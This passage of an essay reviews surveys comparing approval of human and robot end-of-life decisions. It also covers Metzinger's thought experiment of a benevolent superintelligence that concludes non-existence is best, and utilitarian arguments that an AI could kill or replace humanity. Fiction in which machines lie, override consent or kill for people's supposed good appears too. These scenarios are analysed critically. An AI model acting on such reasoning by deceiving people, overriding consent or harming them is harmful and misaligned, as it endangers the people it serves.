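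Study 3 added the missing combination, a human who recommends and a robot who decides, and asked each of 1,154 participants to rate both possible endings. Approval of turning off the ventilator again fell as machines took over more of the process, by about 0.63 points from the all-human to the all-machine team. Approval of keeping it on showed no such trend. But across both endings combined, participants clearly preferred a human to make the final decision, and the difference in this preference between the endings was only just significant (p = 0.049). They may therefore have slightly preferred a human even when Andy stayed alive.

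### When the patient asks to die

Study 4 used a case very close to version 1 of the ventilator case. An elderly patient with a terminal illness feels that he is suffocating and repeatedly asks his doctor for help to die. The doctor is either Roger, a human, or Roger-X, a robot, and does one of four things:

- never starts the respirator (withholding);
- starts the respirator but later removes it (withdrawing);
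- relieves the patient's pain with a treatment that also kills him (dangerous treatment);
- gives drugs in order to end his life (medically assisted death).

Each of the 830 participants read about one doctor and one option. Across the four options, the human doctor scored 0.43 points higher than the machine (0.24 to 0.62).

The paper gives three different accounts of when this gap appears. According to its abstract, the gap disappeared when doctors carried out active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator on the patient's demand. But in the reported comparisons, the human scored significantly higher than the robot for three of the four options, including medically assisted death, and only withdrawing the respirator showed no significant gap. The robot also scored 0.35 points lower for medically assisted death than for its other options. According to the general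 discussion, the gap appeared *only* for medically assisted death. The University of Turku's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans* (2025), repeats the abstract's version and gives lethal injection as its example. Anyone who read only the abstract or the press release would conclude that people don't mind a robot giving a lethal injection to a patient who asks for it, although the data suggest that they do.

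It is also uncertain whether the gap between the human and the robot disappears for withdrawing the respirator. The human scored 0.29 points higher, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70, so the true gap could be zero or as large as the one in the Czech study. In the overall test, the gap did not differ significantly between the four options. For medically assisted death, the robot's drop of 0.35 was significant, but the human's drop of 0.23 was not. That doesn't show a real difference between the two drops, which are only 0.12 points apart.

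The researchers also removed one of the six statements, about whether the doctor did what was best for the patient, after they saw that answers to it followed a different pattern from the rest. This hardly affected the preference for a human, but it made the differences between the four options significant (p fell from 0.08 to 0.02). The researchers disclose this. Although they preregistered all eight studies, they ask readers to treat them as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

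Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the gap for withdrawal depends on whether the patient is conscious, but Andy's story also differs from the other one in the patient's age, illness, suffering and wishes. To isolate the effect of a request, researchers would have to keep the suffocating patient and change only what he says, as in the three versions of the ventilator case.

### Competence and explanations

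Study 5 tested whether people rate a robot lower because they assume it is less competent. The 1,089 participants read that Andy's doctor, John or John-Med, either worked with great precision or made constant mistakes. They then rated both the decision to turn off the ventilator and the decision to keep it on. When both doctors were competent, the gap between them for turning it off was only 0.15 points and no longer significant, but a gap of 0.47 appeared for keeping it on, where the earlier studies had found little or none. If assumed incompetence fully explained the robot's lower ratings, describing it as competent should have closed the first gap without opening the second.

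Laakasuo and colleagues pooled the experiments that compared humans with machines. Participants rated decisions to end a life about a third of a standard deviation lower if a machine was involved, but they rated decisions to keep a patient alive slightly higher with a machine involved. The preference for humans in decisions to end a life is therefore fairly well supported, while the result for keeping a patient alive varies between studies.

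Study 6 tested whether people approve more of a machine that can explain its decision. All 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that turned off the ventilator. For one group, the AI used a method people can follow, such as a decision tree, and briefly explained how this led to the decision. For the other, it used a method such as a deep neural network and said why it could not easily explain the result. The AI also reported that 77% to 97% of its past predictions had been correct, which it said was much better than a senior doctor could achieve.

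The explanation raised approval by 0.21 points, little more than a quarter of the gap in Study 1a. Accuracy also raised approval, and on average an extra 12 percentage points made up for a missing explanation. Together with Study 5, this suggests that better performance could make people more willing to accept such a machine. But the researchers acknowledge that Study 6 can't show how much of the human–robot gap comes from poor explanations, because it had no human doctor. A human doctor who explained a decision clearly might gain just as much approval.

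### Why people judge machines differently

People may simply dislike machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this dislike in driving, law, medicine and war, and attribute it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. But *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* objects that such an aversion should lower approval of everything a machine decides, so it wouldn't predict that people accept a robot nurse who respects a refusal as readily as a human nurse who does the same. Part of the disagreement may come from asking different questions. Most people would say that a child shouldn't make life-and-death decisions, but they might be lenient in judging a child who was forced to make one.

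Another idea is that people judge machines and humans by different moral theories. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites a conclusion drawn from more than 80 experiments, that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. This fits the trolley results well but not Andy's case, since the outcome was the same whoever turned off the ventilator and participants generally favoured it. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes another exception. In eight experiments, 3,752 participants judged rescues after an accident, and they thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved the two people who had caused the accident. If people judged machines purely by outcomes, they should have preferred the robot that saved two.

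People may also hold machines to a higher standard, so that a robot gets no credit for a good decision and extra blame for a bad one. Some patients interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* said they would forgive a human error more readily than an AI's. A higher standard could explain the reaction to forced medication, but it wrongly predicts that the robot doctor would lose approval for keeping Andy's ventilator on, the less popular decision. The idea also conflicts with research cited in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, which found that in real situations people judged humans more wrong and more blameworthy than AI systems that did the same harm.

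Laakasuo and colleagues focus mainly on autonomy. They propose that people sometimes accept a human overriding a patient's will but never accept a robot doing so. This explanation fits the nursing experiments. To apply it to Andy's case, they have to assume that turning off his ventilator violates his autonomy, but nobody knows what he would want, and keeping it on might violate his autonomy just as much. The explanation also doesn't predict the overall preference for the human in Study 4, where the patient had asked for what the doctor did.

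The most plausible explanation of Andy's case may be fear of an irreversible mistake, which a reviewer suggested to the researchers. Wrongly turning off the ventilator kills someone who might have woken up, whereas wrongly keeping it on prolongs a coma. People who trust a robot's prognosis less than a human's therefore have more reason to object when the robot ends a life. The earlier utilitarian calculation uses the same reasoning, since a higher chance of recovery weakens the case for killing. The explanation correctly predicts that the gap for turning off the ventilator will shrink if the robot is known to be competent. But it doesn't predict the new gap for keeping it on, and it explains little about forced medication, where people disapproved of the robot even after its colleagues had praised it.

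No single explanation covers all the results, and Laakasuo and colleagues say that the field still lacks a theory to predict which decisions will produce a gap. Several causes may contribute, and their importance may depend on the story.

### Approval and rightness

These experiments measure what people approve of, which can differ from what is right. In the nursing experiment on outcomes, people approved less of the nurse's decision, whatever it was, if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day. The story mentioned no connection between the decision and the death. Some participants may have suspected one, but if there was none, the death can't have made the decision worse. Medical Xpress' *Can robots have morals?* (2022) reports that when the patient died, people held the human nurse more responsible than the robot, even though they had approved less of the robot for forcing the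 medicine.

People could approve of both doctors and merely approve more of the human, so a gap in the ratings doesn't mean they thought the robot had acted wrongly. We also can't tell from the ratings which group judged correctly. Participants may have been unfair to the robot, or they may have trusted the human doctor too much. Both groups could also be right, if a decision to end a life is better when it comes from someone who can feel compassion and answer for it afterwards. Whether it is better is a philosophical question that more participants wouldn't settle.

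Approval can also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a Croatian survey in which 18.6% agreed that dying people who suffer severely should be enabled to end their own lives, while 40.1% agreed that the law should let doctors help an incurable patient in severe pain to do so on request. The second statement adds a doctor and a legal procedure, so people could consistently accept it and reject the first. Quoting only one figure would give a misleading impression of public opinion.

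Hospitals still have good reasons to take approval seriously. Patients who fear a machine may avoid treatment or hide their wishes from it, and their objections may reveal a fault that its designers missed. But most of the people in these experiments were rating what happened to an imaginary stranger. A robot that withdrew the ventilator from the woman who wants to live would be acting without her consent, even if nearly everyone else approved.

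## The argument that a kind machine would end all life

A doctor who ends a dying woman's life out of mercy may believe that her remaining days hold almost nothing but suffering. In his thought experiment *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a machine that reaches a similar view of nearly every conscious life. Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to create new people.

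### Metzinger's scenario

The machine is a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans in every kind of thinking. Its makers accept it as an authority on ethics as well as on facts. It is also fully benevolent, and it respects human interests and the values its makers gave it, so the usual worry about a powerful machine with harmful goals does not arise. It reasons roughly as follows:

1. Humans place a very high value on happiness, and the machine respects this.
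2. Sentient creatures on Earth suffer, and have their preferences frustrated, much more often than they could ever discover for themselves. Almost none of them achieves a positive or even a neutral balance over its life.
3. Suffering is more than happiness with a minus sign, because it brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. Most people already think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier. So they implicitly value reducing suffering even more than increasing happiness.
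4. Nobody can suffer from their own non-existence.
5. Non-existence is therefore in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on this planet.
6. Humans can't see this because of "existence bias", an evolved tendency to do almost anything to go on existing.

The machine then "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger does not specify what it does.

He claims only that the scenario contains no contradiction, so a machine could conceivably arrive at anti-natalism for purely ethical reasons. He doesn't predict that this will happen or give it a probability. In his view, sentences about what we ought to do are neither true nor false, so the machine hasn't discovered a moral fact. It is only using better data to make our own values consistent. He also admits that the second premise might be false, or that meditation, new drugs or brain technology could make it false, perhaps with the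 machine's help. He calls this happier possibility Scenario 2, but points out that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became enlightened and vegan.

It is less clear whether the scenario involves killing. Metzinger explains that anti-natalists generally do not call for killing anyone who already exists. They want people to stop having children, so that humanity ends peacefully. The machine's conclusion likewise concerns only *future* beings. If the machine only persuaded people not to have children, nobody would die earlier, and this would not be mercy killing.

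But the premises give the machine no reason to stop there. A woman who dies painlessly in her sleep will not suffer from her non-existence either, and her death prevents whatever suffering lay ahead of her. Persuasion would probably fail anyway. Metzinger expects humans to declare war on such a machine at once. In *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), a German version of the essay, he adds that the machine would know this in advance. Wild animals can't be persuaded, so the machine would have to sterilise or kill them.

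### The benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers discussed a similar case long before anyone applied it to machines. Karl Popper suggested replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Taken as a complete moral theory, this is negative utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if no available alternative would cause less suffering. Happiness counts only to the extent that it affects how much people suffer.

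In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied with the example of a "benevolent world-exploder", a ruler who has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought we should certainly call this wicked.

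The theory also has strange implications for single killings. Smart argued that painless murder would benefit the victim, and that even a slightly painful murder usually would, because the toothache and illness ahead of him would hurt more than a quick stabbing. On this view, the victim's family should be glad for him, and if murder threatened to cause social chaos, the state could issue licences for it.

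Popper himself had other principles, including opposition to tyranny, which the world-exploder presumably violates. Smart's brother, J.J.C. Smart, in a later article also called *Negative utilitarianism*, thought it uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian in this sense. That seems fair to Popper, but the same defence would not apply to a machine whose only goal was to reduce suffering.

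Metzinger's machine comes close to this, since it becomes an "efficient minimizer" of suffering. But he leaves open whether it would give suffering absolute priority over happiness or only extra weight. With extra weight, the value of a life is:

Value = happiness − k × suffering

Suppose a life contains 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If the weight on suffering, k, is 1, as in traditional utilitarianism, the life is worth +80. If k is 5, it is worth 0, and if k is 10, it is worth −100. Socrethics, a website on ethics, describes absolute priority as the limiting case in which the weight of happiness approaches zero. A machine that weighted suffering heavily enough could therefore conclude that an ordinary happy life was worse than none, even if it found no suffering that the person had overlooked.

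### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar has a different argument for anti-natalism, which doesn't require most lives to be bad. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, he compares a life with the alternative in which that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

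Never existing is better in the first row and, Benatar holds, no worse in the second, because there is nobody to miss the pleasure. It therefore has an advantage and no disadvantage, so coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure the life contains.

Benatar defends the table by arguing that it explains judgements most people already make. We think it wrong to create a child who would be miserable, but we don't think anyone has a duty to create a happy one for that child's sake. We are sad about people suffering in distant countries, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty planet. Thaddeus Metz suggests a simpler explanation of the first pair, that starting a life is permissible if and only if the life would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this merely restates the judgements.

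He may be right about that, but his own explanation implies that a single headache in an otherwise perfect life would make being born a harm to the person who lived it. Many people will find this harder to believe than the claim that pleasure counts in favour of a life, and will reject the second row.

Even if Benatar is right, it does not follow that anyone should die. He distinguishes a life worth *starting* from a life worth *continuing*. People who exist usually have a strong interest in staying alive, which only a very bad life would outweigh, whereas people who never exist have no such interest. He wants people to stop having children, so that humanity dies out as those already alive die naturally.

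Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that Benatar's view nevertheless makes suicide preferable for nearly everyone. Benatar replied that it does so only when combined with another view, such as Epicurus's claim that death does not harm the person who dies. Metzinger's fourth premise is similar but weaker, because death might harm someone by depriving her of a good future without making her suffer. But a machine that counts only suffering would ignore that deprivation and could carry out the killing that Benatar rejects.

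### From one patient to everyone

Death may be better for the woman on the ventilator because of what her remaining days would be like. Her inability to suffer from non-existence doesn't make death better, since a healthy woman with fifty good years ahead couldn't suffer from it either. Metzinger's scenario extends the case for death from one patient to everyone through its second premise, that almost no life reaches even a neutral balance. If this is true, the healthy woman's situation is more like the dying woman's than she realises. Smart's ruler doesn't need this premise, because strict negative utilitarianism gives no weight to the good years, so any future suffering is enough to make the case for death.

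In the argument, the existence bias explains why almost everyone would disagree with the machine and gives the machine a reason to discount their wishes. On this view, the woman who asks to die is a rare person who sees her situation clearly, and everyone else is like the woman who wants to live but supposedly should not.

The evidence for the second premise is much weaker than the argument needs. Benatar cites psychological research showing that people overestimate how well their lives are going. Saul Smilansky objects that people report more happiness in societies where we would expect them to be happier, which suggests that their reports are at least partly accurate. Benatar answers that people everywhere could overestimate their well-being even though conditions differ between countries. This is possible, but people can overestimate how good their lives are and still have good lives.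 Benatar himself says that someone can overrate a life that is worth continuing.

The existence bias has the same limitation. Evolution would favour creatures that clung to life whether their lives were good or bad. The wish to live is therefore poor evidence that life is good, but it isn't evidence that life is bad either.

Better measurement would solve only part of the problem. Benatar accepts that people can't be mistaken about whether they are feeling pleasure or pain now, so researchers could ask them at random moments instead of relying on their view of life as a whole. The machine would still have to choose the weight k and decide which experiences count as neutral. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, reports in *The World Destruction Argument* (2017) that he can't detect that he has ever had an experience above neutral, and that he has mainly felt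 relief at what people call life's high points. He grants that people who disagree may just be using different labels.

He also cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to +10. For chickens raised for meat, one gave +3 and the other −8. A superintelligence might know far more about chickens than either expert, but it could not determine from that knowledge alone what kind of life should score zero.

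### Trusting the machine

Metzinger stipulates that the machine is a moral authority. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor questions whether anyone could build such a machine without first settling much of the ethics. Its makers would have to specify what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism". If they told the machine to infer people's values from their choices, it would never conclude that those choices were biased. If they told it to work out what people would want after informed reflection, it could resolve the inconsistencies in what people want now in many ways. Its conclusion might therefore depend on a decision its makers took before it began to reason.

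This objection is particularly strong because Metzinger denies that there are moral facts. A doctor can know more than her patient about his lungs because their condition doesn't depend on what he thinks. But if the machine is only interpreting our values, our considered rejection of its conclusion is evidence that it has interpreted them wrongly. Gloor suggests that we might trust the machine if it could persuade us by argument, without trickery. In Metzinger's scenario, however, most people could never accept the conclusion, however good the arguments were, so this check would always fail. Metzinger could reply that people have often been blind to their own moral errors. Gloor agrees that they have, and leaves open whether we should rule out in advance any verdict that treats our preference for existing as a bias.

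Gloor also complains that the scenario covers only experiences, not life goals. The machine aims to reduce preference frustration that someone *consciously experiences*. If it killed a novelist painlessly halfway through her book, she would never experience the frustration, so the machine would count nothing against killing her. Under Singer's preference utilitarianism, her thwarted wish to finish the book and go on living would count whether or not she felt the loss. This is a strong objection to killing her, but a weaker one to preventing births, since people who never exist have no plans to interrupt. However, some people want children, and the machine would have to weigh their preferences too.

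### Replacing everyone with happier beings

R. N. Smart himself suggested that a utilitarian who counts happiness as well as suffering could condemn the world-exploder by pointing to the enjoyment in the lives he would destroy. Knutsson replies that this view has a parallel problem. If the world-exploder could also create new beings who would be happier than the people he killed, traditional utilitarianism could require him to kill everyone and replace them.

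With invented totals for a whole population, the two theories compare as follows:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Negative utilitarian score | Traditional utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 20 | −20 | +80 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create happier beings | 300 | 50 | −50 | +250 |

The second option is best under negative utilitarianism and the third under traditional utilitarianism, so neither theory supports leaving people alone. Traditional utilitarianism requires replacing people even if the replacements would be only slightly happier, because any increase in total well-being is enough. Knutsson points out that it would require replacing the inhabitants of a paradise for the same reason.

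Writers on AI have described kind machines that might end human life. *Absolutist AI* (2023) supposes that the resources that keep a hundred humans happy could support a million beings, each ten times as happy, for 100,000 times the total wellbeing. A machine trained to maximise wellbeing might therefore rate replacing humans as a great improvement. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a related passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If hedonistic utilitarianism were objectively true, and a superintelligence were bound to discover and act on it, building one would doom humanity.

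Knutsson concludes that world destruction is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. He even finds the traditional theory's result more objectionable, because it involves killing to make room for happier beings rather than to prevent something worse. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, and gives euthanasia for an injured animal as one example.

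The comparison with euthanasia works for a creature in agony, but much less well for a contented person who will have a few more headaches. Still, Knutsson identifies a real difference in motive. A machine that killed people to spare them suffering would at least be acting for their sake, so its act could count as involuntary euthanasia. If it killed them to make room for others, the killing would not be merciful. But showing that traditional utilitarianism has an equally bad problem does not defend negative utilitarianism against someone who rejects both theories.

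Both kinds of utilitarian can reply that killing everyone would probably not be the best option in practice. Knutsson mentions that creatures capable of suffering might evolve again, and that surviving humans might one day reduce the suffering of wild animals. An attempt to use AI to kill everyone could also create far more suffering than it prevented. These are good reasons for caution, but relying on them makes everyone's safety depend on the machine's predictions.

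### A right not to be saved

A right to life does not depend on such forecasts. On Foot's account, the right that protects the wounded soldier would also protect eight billion people. The machine could not remove that right by showing that evolution had distorted their wish to live, since people need capacity only to waive the right. Benatar thinks that even an irrational preference for living can matter, as an irrational fear of heights matters when someone decides whether to take a cable car.

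A machine that respected people's rights would still be allowed to argue for childlessness, as long as it didn't deceive anyone, but not to sterilise people secretly, which would violate their rights over their own bodies even though it killed nobody. *Absolutist AI* extends the objection to the machine's makers, arguing that a few engineers have no right to build technology meant to destroy other people's lives and communities.

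Such a limit may be hard to build into a machine. We could try to stop a wellbeing maximiser from replacing us by training it to treat humans as more valuable than any number of happier beings. *Absolutist AI* warns that the machine might then conclude that human DNA is what gives humans this special value. It could replace people with many creatures that had human DNA but felt nothing.

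## Fictional machines faced with a suffering person

Laakasuo and colleagues call science fiction "strikingly silent" on assisted dying. They mention only two exceptions, both episodes of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. These are probably "Half a Life" (1991), about a people who must kill themselves at 60, and "Ethics" (1992), in which a paralysed officer asks a friend to help him die. No machine makes the decision in either episode.

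Assisted dying appears in fiction. In the film *Soylent Green* (1973) an old man goes to a government clinic to die, and Kurt Vonnegut's story "Welcome to the Monkey House" (1968) has suicide parlours. Fictional machines often deal with people who suffer, but writers rarely have one consider a dying patient's request. More often the machine follows a simple rule about protecting people or keeping them happy, and the story is about how the rule goes wrong.

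### Asimov's First Law as a rule for the ventilator case

The best-known rules of this kind are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to stand by while they come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

The two halves of the First Law conflict over the woman on the ventilator. A robot that gives her a lethal injection injures her, if death is a harm, but one that keeps her on the ventilator allows her to suffocate for 20 days. Unless the robot has a third option, it has to decide which harm is greater, and the law provides no way to compare them. Her wish counts only under the Second Law, which the First always overrides.

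| What the robot counts as the greater harm | She asks to die | She cannot state a wish | She wants to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Keep her alive | Keep her alive | Keep her alive |
| 20 days of suffocation | Kill her | Kill her | Kill her |
| Whichever she most wants to avoid | Kill her | No verdict | Keep her alive |

In the second row, the law *requires* the robot to kill a woman who wants to live, because it forbids the robot from letting her suffer through inaction. Her wishes matter only in the third row, where they are part of the definition of harm.

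The inaction clause also removes the difference between killing and letting die. A robot that counts death as the greater harm can't withdraw a patient's ventilator at her request. It can't let her doctors withdraw it either, and if they did, it would have to reconnect her against her will.

In "Little Lost Robot", a story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), some robots lack this clause. Scientists at a space station sometimes work in weak gamma radiation that is safe for half an hour. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to drag them out, because a scientist might forget the time and stay for an hour. Slightly stronger radiation destroys a robot's brain before it reaches him. Ordering the robots to stay away doesn't help, since the First Law outranks the Second. The government therefore secretly commissions a few robots whose First Law only forbids harming a human.

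In one respect, a robot of this kind would treat the woman who asks to die better. It could let her doctors withdraw the ventilator, though it still couldn't give her the injection. But Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, finds a loophole. The robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to. Dropping the weight would not break the shortened law, because the robot could still save him at that moment, and failing to catch it would be mere inaction. Anaesthetists routinely give a patient a drug that stops her breathing and then ventilate her. In the same way, a robot with the shortened law could give the drug and then leave the ventilator off.

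The ordinary robots have the opposite fault, because they treat a remote chance of harm as a reason to intervene. If one counted death as the greater harm, it would probably refuse to sedate the woman deeply, since the drugs might hasten her death. She would then suffocate for 20 days because of a risk she might gladly accept.

### When hurt feelings count as harm

In "Liar!", another story in the collection, Asimov widens the meaning of "harm". A manufacturing fault lets a robot called Herbie read minds, so he knows what people hope to hear and tells them that. He tells Calvin that a colleague she secretly loves also loves her, although the man is about to marry someone else. He tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will replace him. Calvin works out that Herbie counts hurt feelings and disappointed hopes as injuries, so the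 First Law forces him to lie.

Calvin takes revenge on Herbie by confronting him with a dilemma. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong when the company built him, but it would humiliate them to learn the answer from a machine. Herbie will hurt them whether or not he tells them. Calvin repeats this until he screams and collapses, and he never speaks again.

The story assumes that every hurt counts, even one the person would choose. A robot like Herbie would be dangerous at a deathbed. If the woman on the ventilator hoped to recover, he would tell her she would. If she had decided to die and wanted to hear that nothing else could relieve her, he might tell her so even if it was false. Her request would then satisfy the third row of the table, but it could depend on a lie.

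Asimov's First Law has no exception for consent, and his robots have no way to represent the idea that a person may accept a harm. A patient can ask for an honest prognosis, knowing that it will upset her, and a doctor who gives it does not wrong her. With an exception for consent, Herbie could tell people the truth when they asked for it. A robot could also let a competent patient refuse ventilation and, depending on how far the exception went, might be able to give her a lethal injection.

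Herbie also collapses partly because he cannot choose the lesser of two hurts. A program that compared them would get stuck only if they were exactly equal, and even then it would not have to break down. Jeremy, the early utilitarian program, displays both actions when they tie.

### Machines that prevent all harm

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about androids called humanoids, built to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over one activity after another because each carries some risk, until people have almost nothing left to do. If someone is still unhappy, the humanoids operate on his brain. Their inventor tries to stop them and fails, and they operate on him too. Afterward he is content and believes he only imagined inventing them.

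The humanoids would deal with the woman who asks to die by surgically removing her wish. A utilitarian who counted only her present preferences could then find nothing wrong with her condition, so the objection has to be that the humanoids ignored her earlier wish. Williamson's plot depends on the assumption that safety and contentment are all that matter in a life. No one in it has suffering that the humanoids can't treat, so they never have to choose between protecting a person's life and protecting her from pain.

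In Roger Williams's 1994 novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a supercomputer that follows the Three Laws discovers how to move matter at will. It examines a nearby hospital and finds Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old patient in severe pain, though it doesn't realise at first that she is suffering. Tumours make up nearly a tenth of her weight, and her nurse has been stealing her morphine for years. Another nurse trusts the chart and gives her a dose meant for someone with a high tolerance, and her heart stops.

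The morphine overdose had given Caroline her first real relief in years, but Prime Intellect can't allow her to die through inaction. It squeezes her heart until it can restore the rhythm, then spends three minutes removing the morphine from her body one molecule at a time. Her pain comes back and she moans, but the machine doesn't yet know about pain, although it has a very detailed record of what is killing her.

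It doesn't ask for her permission either. Its rules take consent into account, but a threat to someone's life overrides it. Lawrence, the programmer who built the machine, has just told it that changing a person's body without permission is a First Law violation of severity two. Only directly causing a death is severity one, the most serious level. He then tries to forbid it from using technology on people's surroundings without their permission, and the machine rejects this because it conflicts with the rescue.

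The machine goes on to cure Caroline and make everyone immortal. Centuries later Lawrence explains to her how it decides when to act. As Williams describes the calculation, each Law has a number called an action potential:

Action potential = impact under the Law of acting / impact of not acting

When the number falls below 1, the machine has to act. Suppose it used this rule to decide whether to give the woman on the ventilator a lethal injection, with her remaining suffering at 100 units, as in the earlier utilitarian calculation. If her death counted as a harm of 50, the result would be 0.5 and the machine would have to kill her. If it counted as 1,000, the result would be 10 and the machine would not have to act. In the novel, death is the gravest possible violation, so the number would stay well above 1. As with HERA's version of double effect, the verdict depends on the value a programmer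 has given to death. The formula also cannot classify a killing as permitted but not required, since any result below 1 makes it a duty.

Lawrence worries about numbers very close to 1, because acting could push the number back across that threshold and trap the software in a loop. This could easily happen with a patient who has mixed feelings. If she became frightened when the machine prepared the injection, the number would rise above 1 and the machine would stop. Her suffocation would continue, and the number would fall again. A doctor would talk to her instead of continuing to calculate.

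Some of the novel's immortals, called Death Jockeys, amuse themselves by being killed in elaborate ways. They first sign a contract that stops the machine from rescuing them if they change their minds, and the machine revives them afterwards. Unlike a person who waives her right to life in Feinberg's sense, Death Jockeys can't take back their consent while the contract lasts. That may be tolerable when death is brief, but the same contract would be deeply wrong in a hospital, where death is permanent.

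Williams also takes the reasoning of Asimov's gamma-field robots much further. Prime Intellect shuts down hundreds of planets with life on them because of a very small risk that their inhabitants will one day do very great harm to humans. Lawrence had defined "human" so that it excluded those inhabitants, and by then he can look at the machine's rules but can't change them. In a later note, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams says that Lawrence didn't know about research on goal systems that might have prevented this.

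The plot rests on the assumption that no amount of suffering or boredom can be as bad as death. The novel is a good attack on this assumption, but it mostly avoids mercy killing, because the machine can cure every disease and nobody has to choose between dying and living in agony. Caroline complains that an easy life without end has no meaning. That is a reason for a healthy person to want to die, but it is harder for others to act on than unbearable pain.

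### Machines that remove unhappy people

In "Smile", a 2017 episode of *Doctor Who*, robots look after the first settlers on a distant planet and are supposed to keep them happy. An old woman dies, and the people who loved her grieve. The robots have no experience of grief and treat it as a problem to eliminate, so they kill the people who feel it. Each death leaves more people grieving, and the killing spreads through the settlement. The Doctor stops the robots by erasing their memories.

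The robots' rule resembles the one Metzinger's machine follows, except that they react to a person's present mood rather than the balance of her whole life. A grieving settler might rate her days at −5 for two months and at +5 for the next 10,000 days. Killing her would prevent about 300 units of suffering but also 50,000 units of happiness. The robots' mistake is therefore partly a miscalculation, which better forecasting could correct.

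"Smile" has no character whose misery will last until she dies. If the woman on the ventilator were in the story, better forecasting would not save her, because the robots would be right that her remaining days would be bad. They would kill her even if she wanted to live. Because the story's robots look stupid, the plot works without explaining what would be wrong with more intelligent robots that did the same thing.

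*The Machine Stops*, a much older story by Forster (1909), is set in a future where people live alone in underground rooms and a vast machine supplies everything they need. Their society kills every baby who seems likely to grow up strong. In a passage reprinted in LitCharts' *The Machine Stops*, the narrator defends this as kindness, because an athlete "would never have been happy" underground and would have longed for trees to climb and rivers to swim in.

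The narrator then adds that the strong must die so "that the Machine may progress", which reveals the real motive. If the aim were the child's happiness, the obvious alternative would be to let him live on the surface. The defence depends on assuming that a person who doesn't fit his surroundings is better off dead, and it leaves out the option of changing the surroundings. People who rate a disabled person's life from the outside can make the same mistake by overlooking that he mostly needs a ramp or a helper.

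### People kept alive in torment

In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the machine causes the suffering and its victims carry out the mercy killings. A computer called AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it hates. It has tortured them for 109 years and does not let them kill themselves. During a fight in an ice cavern, the narrator, Ted, sees a chance to free the others. He stabs two of them with icicles, a woman called Ellen kills the third, and Ted kills Ellen. AM stops him before he can kill himself and turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't harm itself.

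Ellison has removed most of the doubts that make real cases difficult. The suffering is extreme and endless, and no drug can relieve it. Because death would prevent unlimited suffering, the recovery threshold in the earlier utilitarian calculation approaches 100%, so Ted should act even if rescue is quite likely.

Ted has no time to ask the others whether they want to die. They could have consented but did not, so two of the deaths he causes count as involuntary euthanasia, though most readers probably forgive him. Ellen's case is less clear, since she understood what he was doing and joined in. As she dies, Ted can't read her expression, and he hopes that it was gratitude. The story's premise is that some lives are so bad that anyone would want to escape them, but Ted's hope shows that even he would like to be sure she wanted to die.

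In the video game *SOMA* (2015), an AI runs an undersea research station after a comet has wiped out life on the surface. Its task is to keep humanity alive, so it attaches dying people to machinery and puts copies of human minds into robots, some of which believe they are still human. The AI isn't cruel, but it has no standard for whether any of these lives is worth living. The robots in "Smile" make the opposite error by considering only how people feel.

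Late in the game the main character, Simon, meets Sarah, who may be the last living human being. She is frail and depends on a life-support machine, and she asks him to switch it off and stay with her while she dies. The player can agree or leave her alive, and the ending is the same either way. Her request is close to version 1 of the ventilator case, except that she asks for treatment to be withdrawn rather than for an injection.

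Simon is a digital copy of a man who died long before, although he seems to be the human in this story. *SOMA* is therefore one of the few works in which an artificial mind has to decide whether to grant a suffering person's request to die. The game gives Simon a human's memories and apparently a human's feelings, which avoids the question of whether a machine could feel compassion. If he really has those feelings, he would meet Véliz's requirement that a moral agent have felt something. The reasoning is also left to the player, since Simon doesn't have to say why he agrees or refuses. He has no doctor to consult and no sedative to offer.

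### Asking a machine for death

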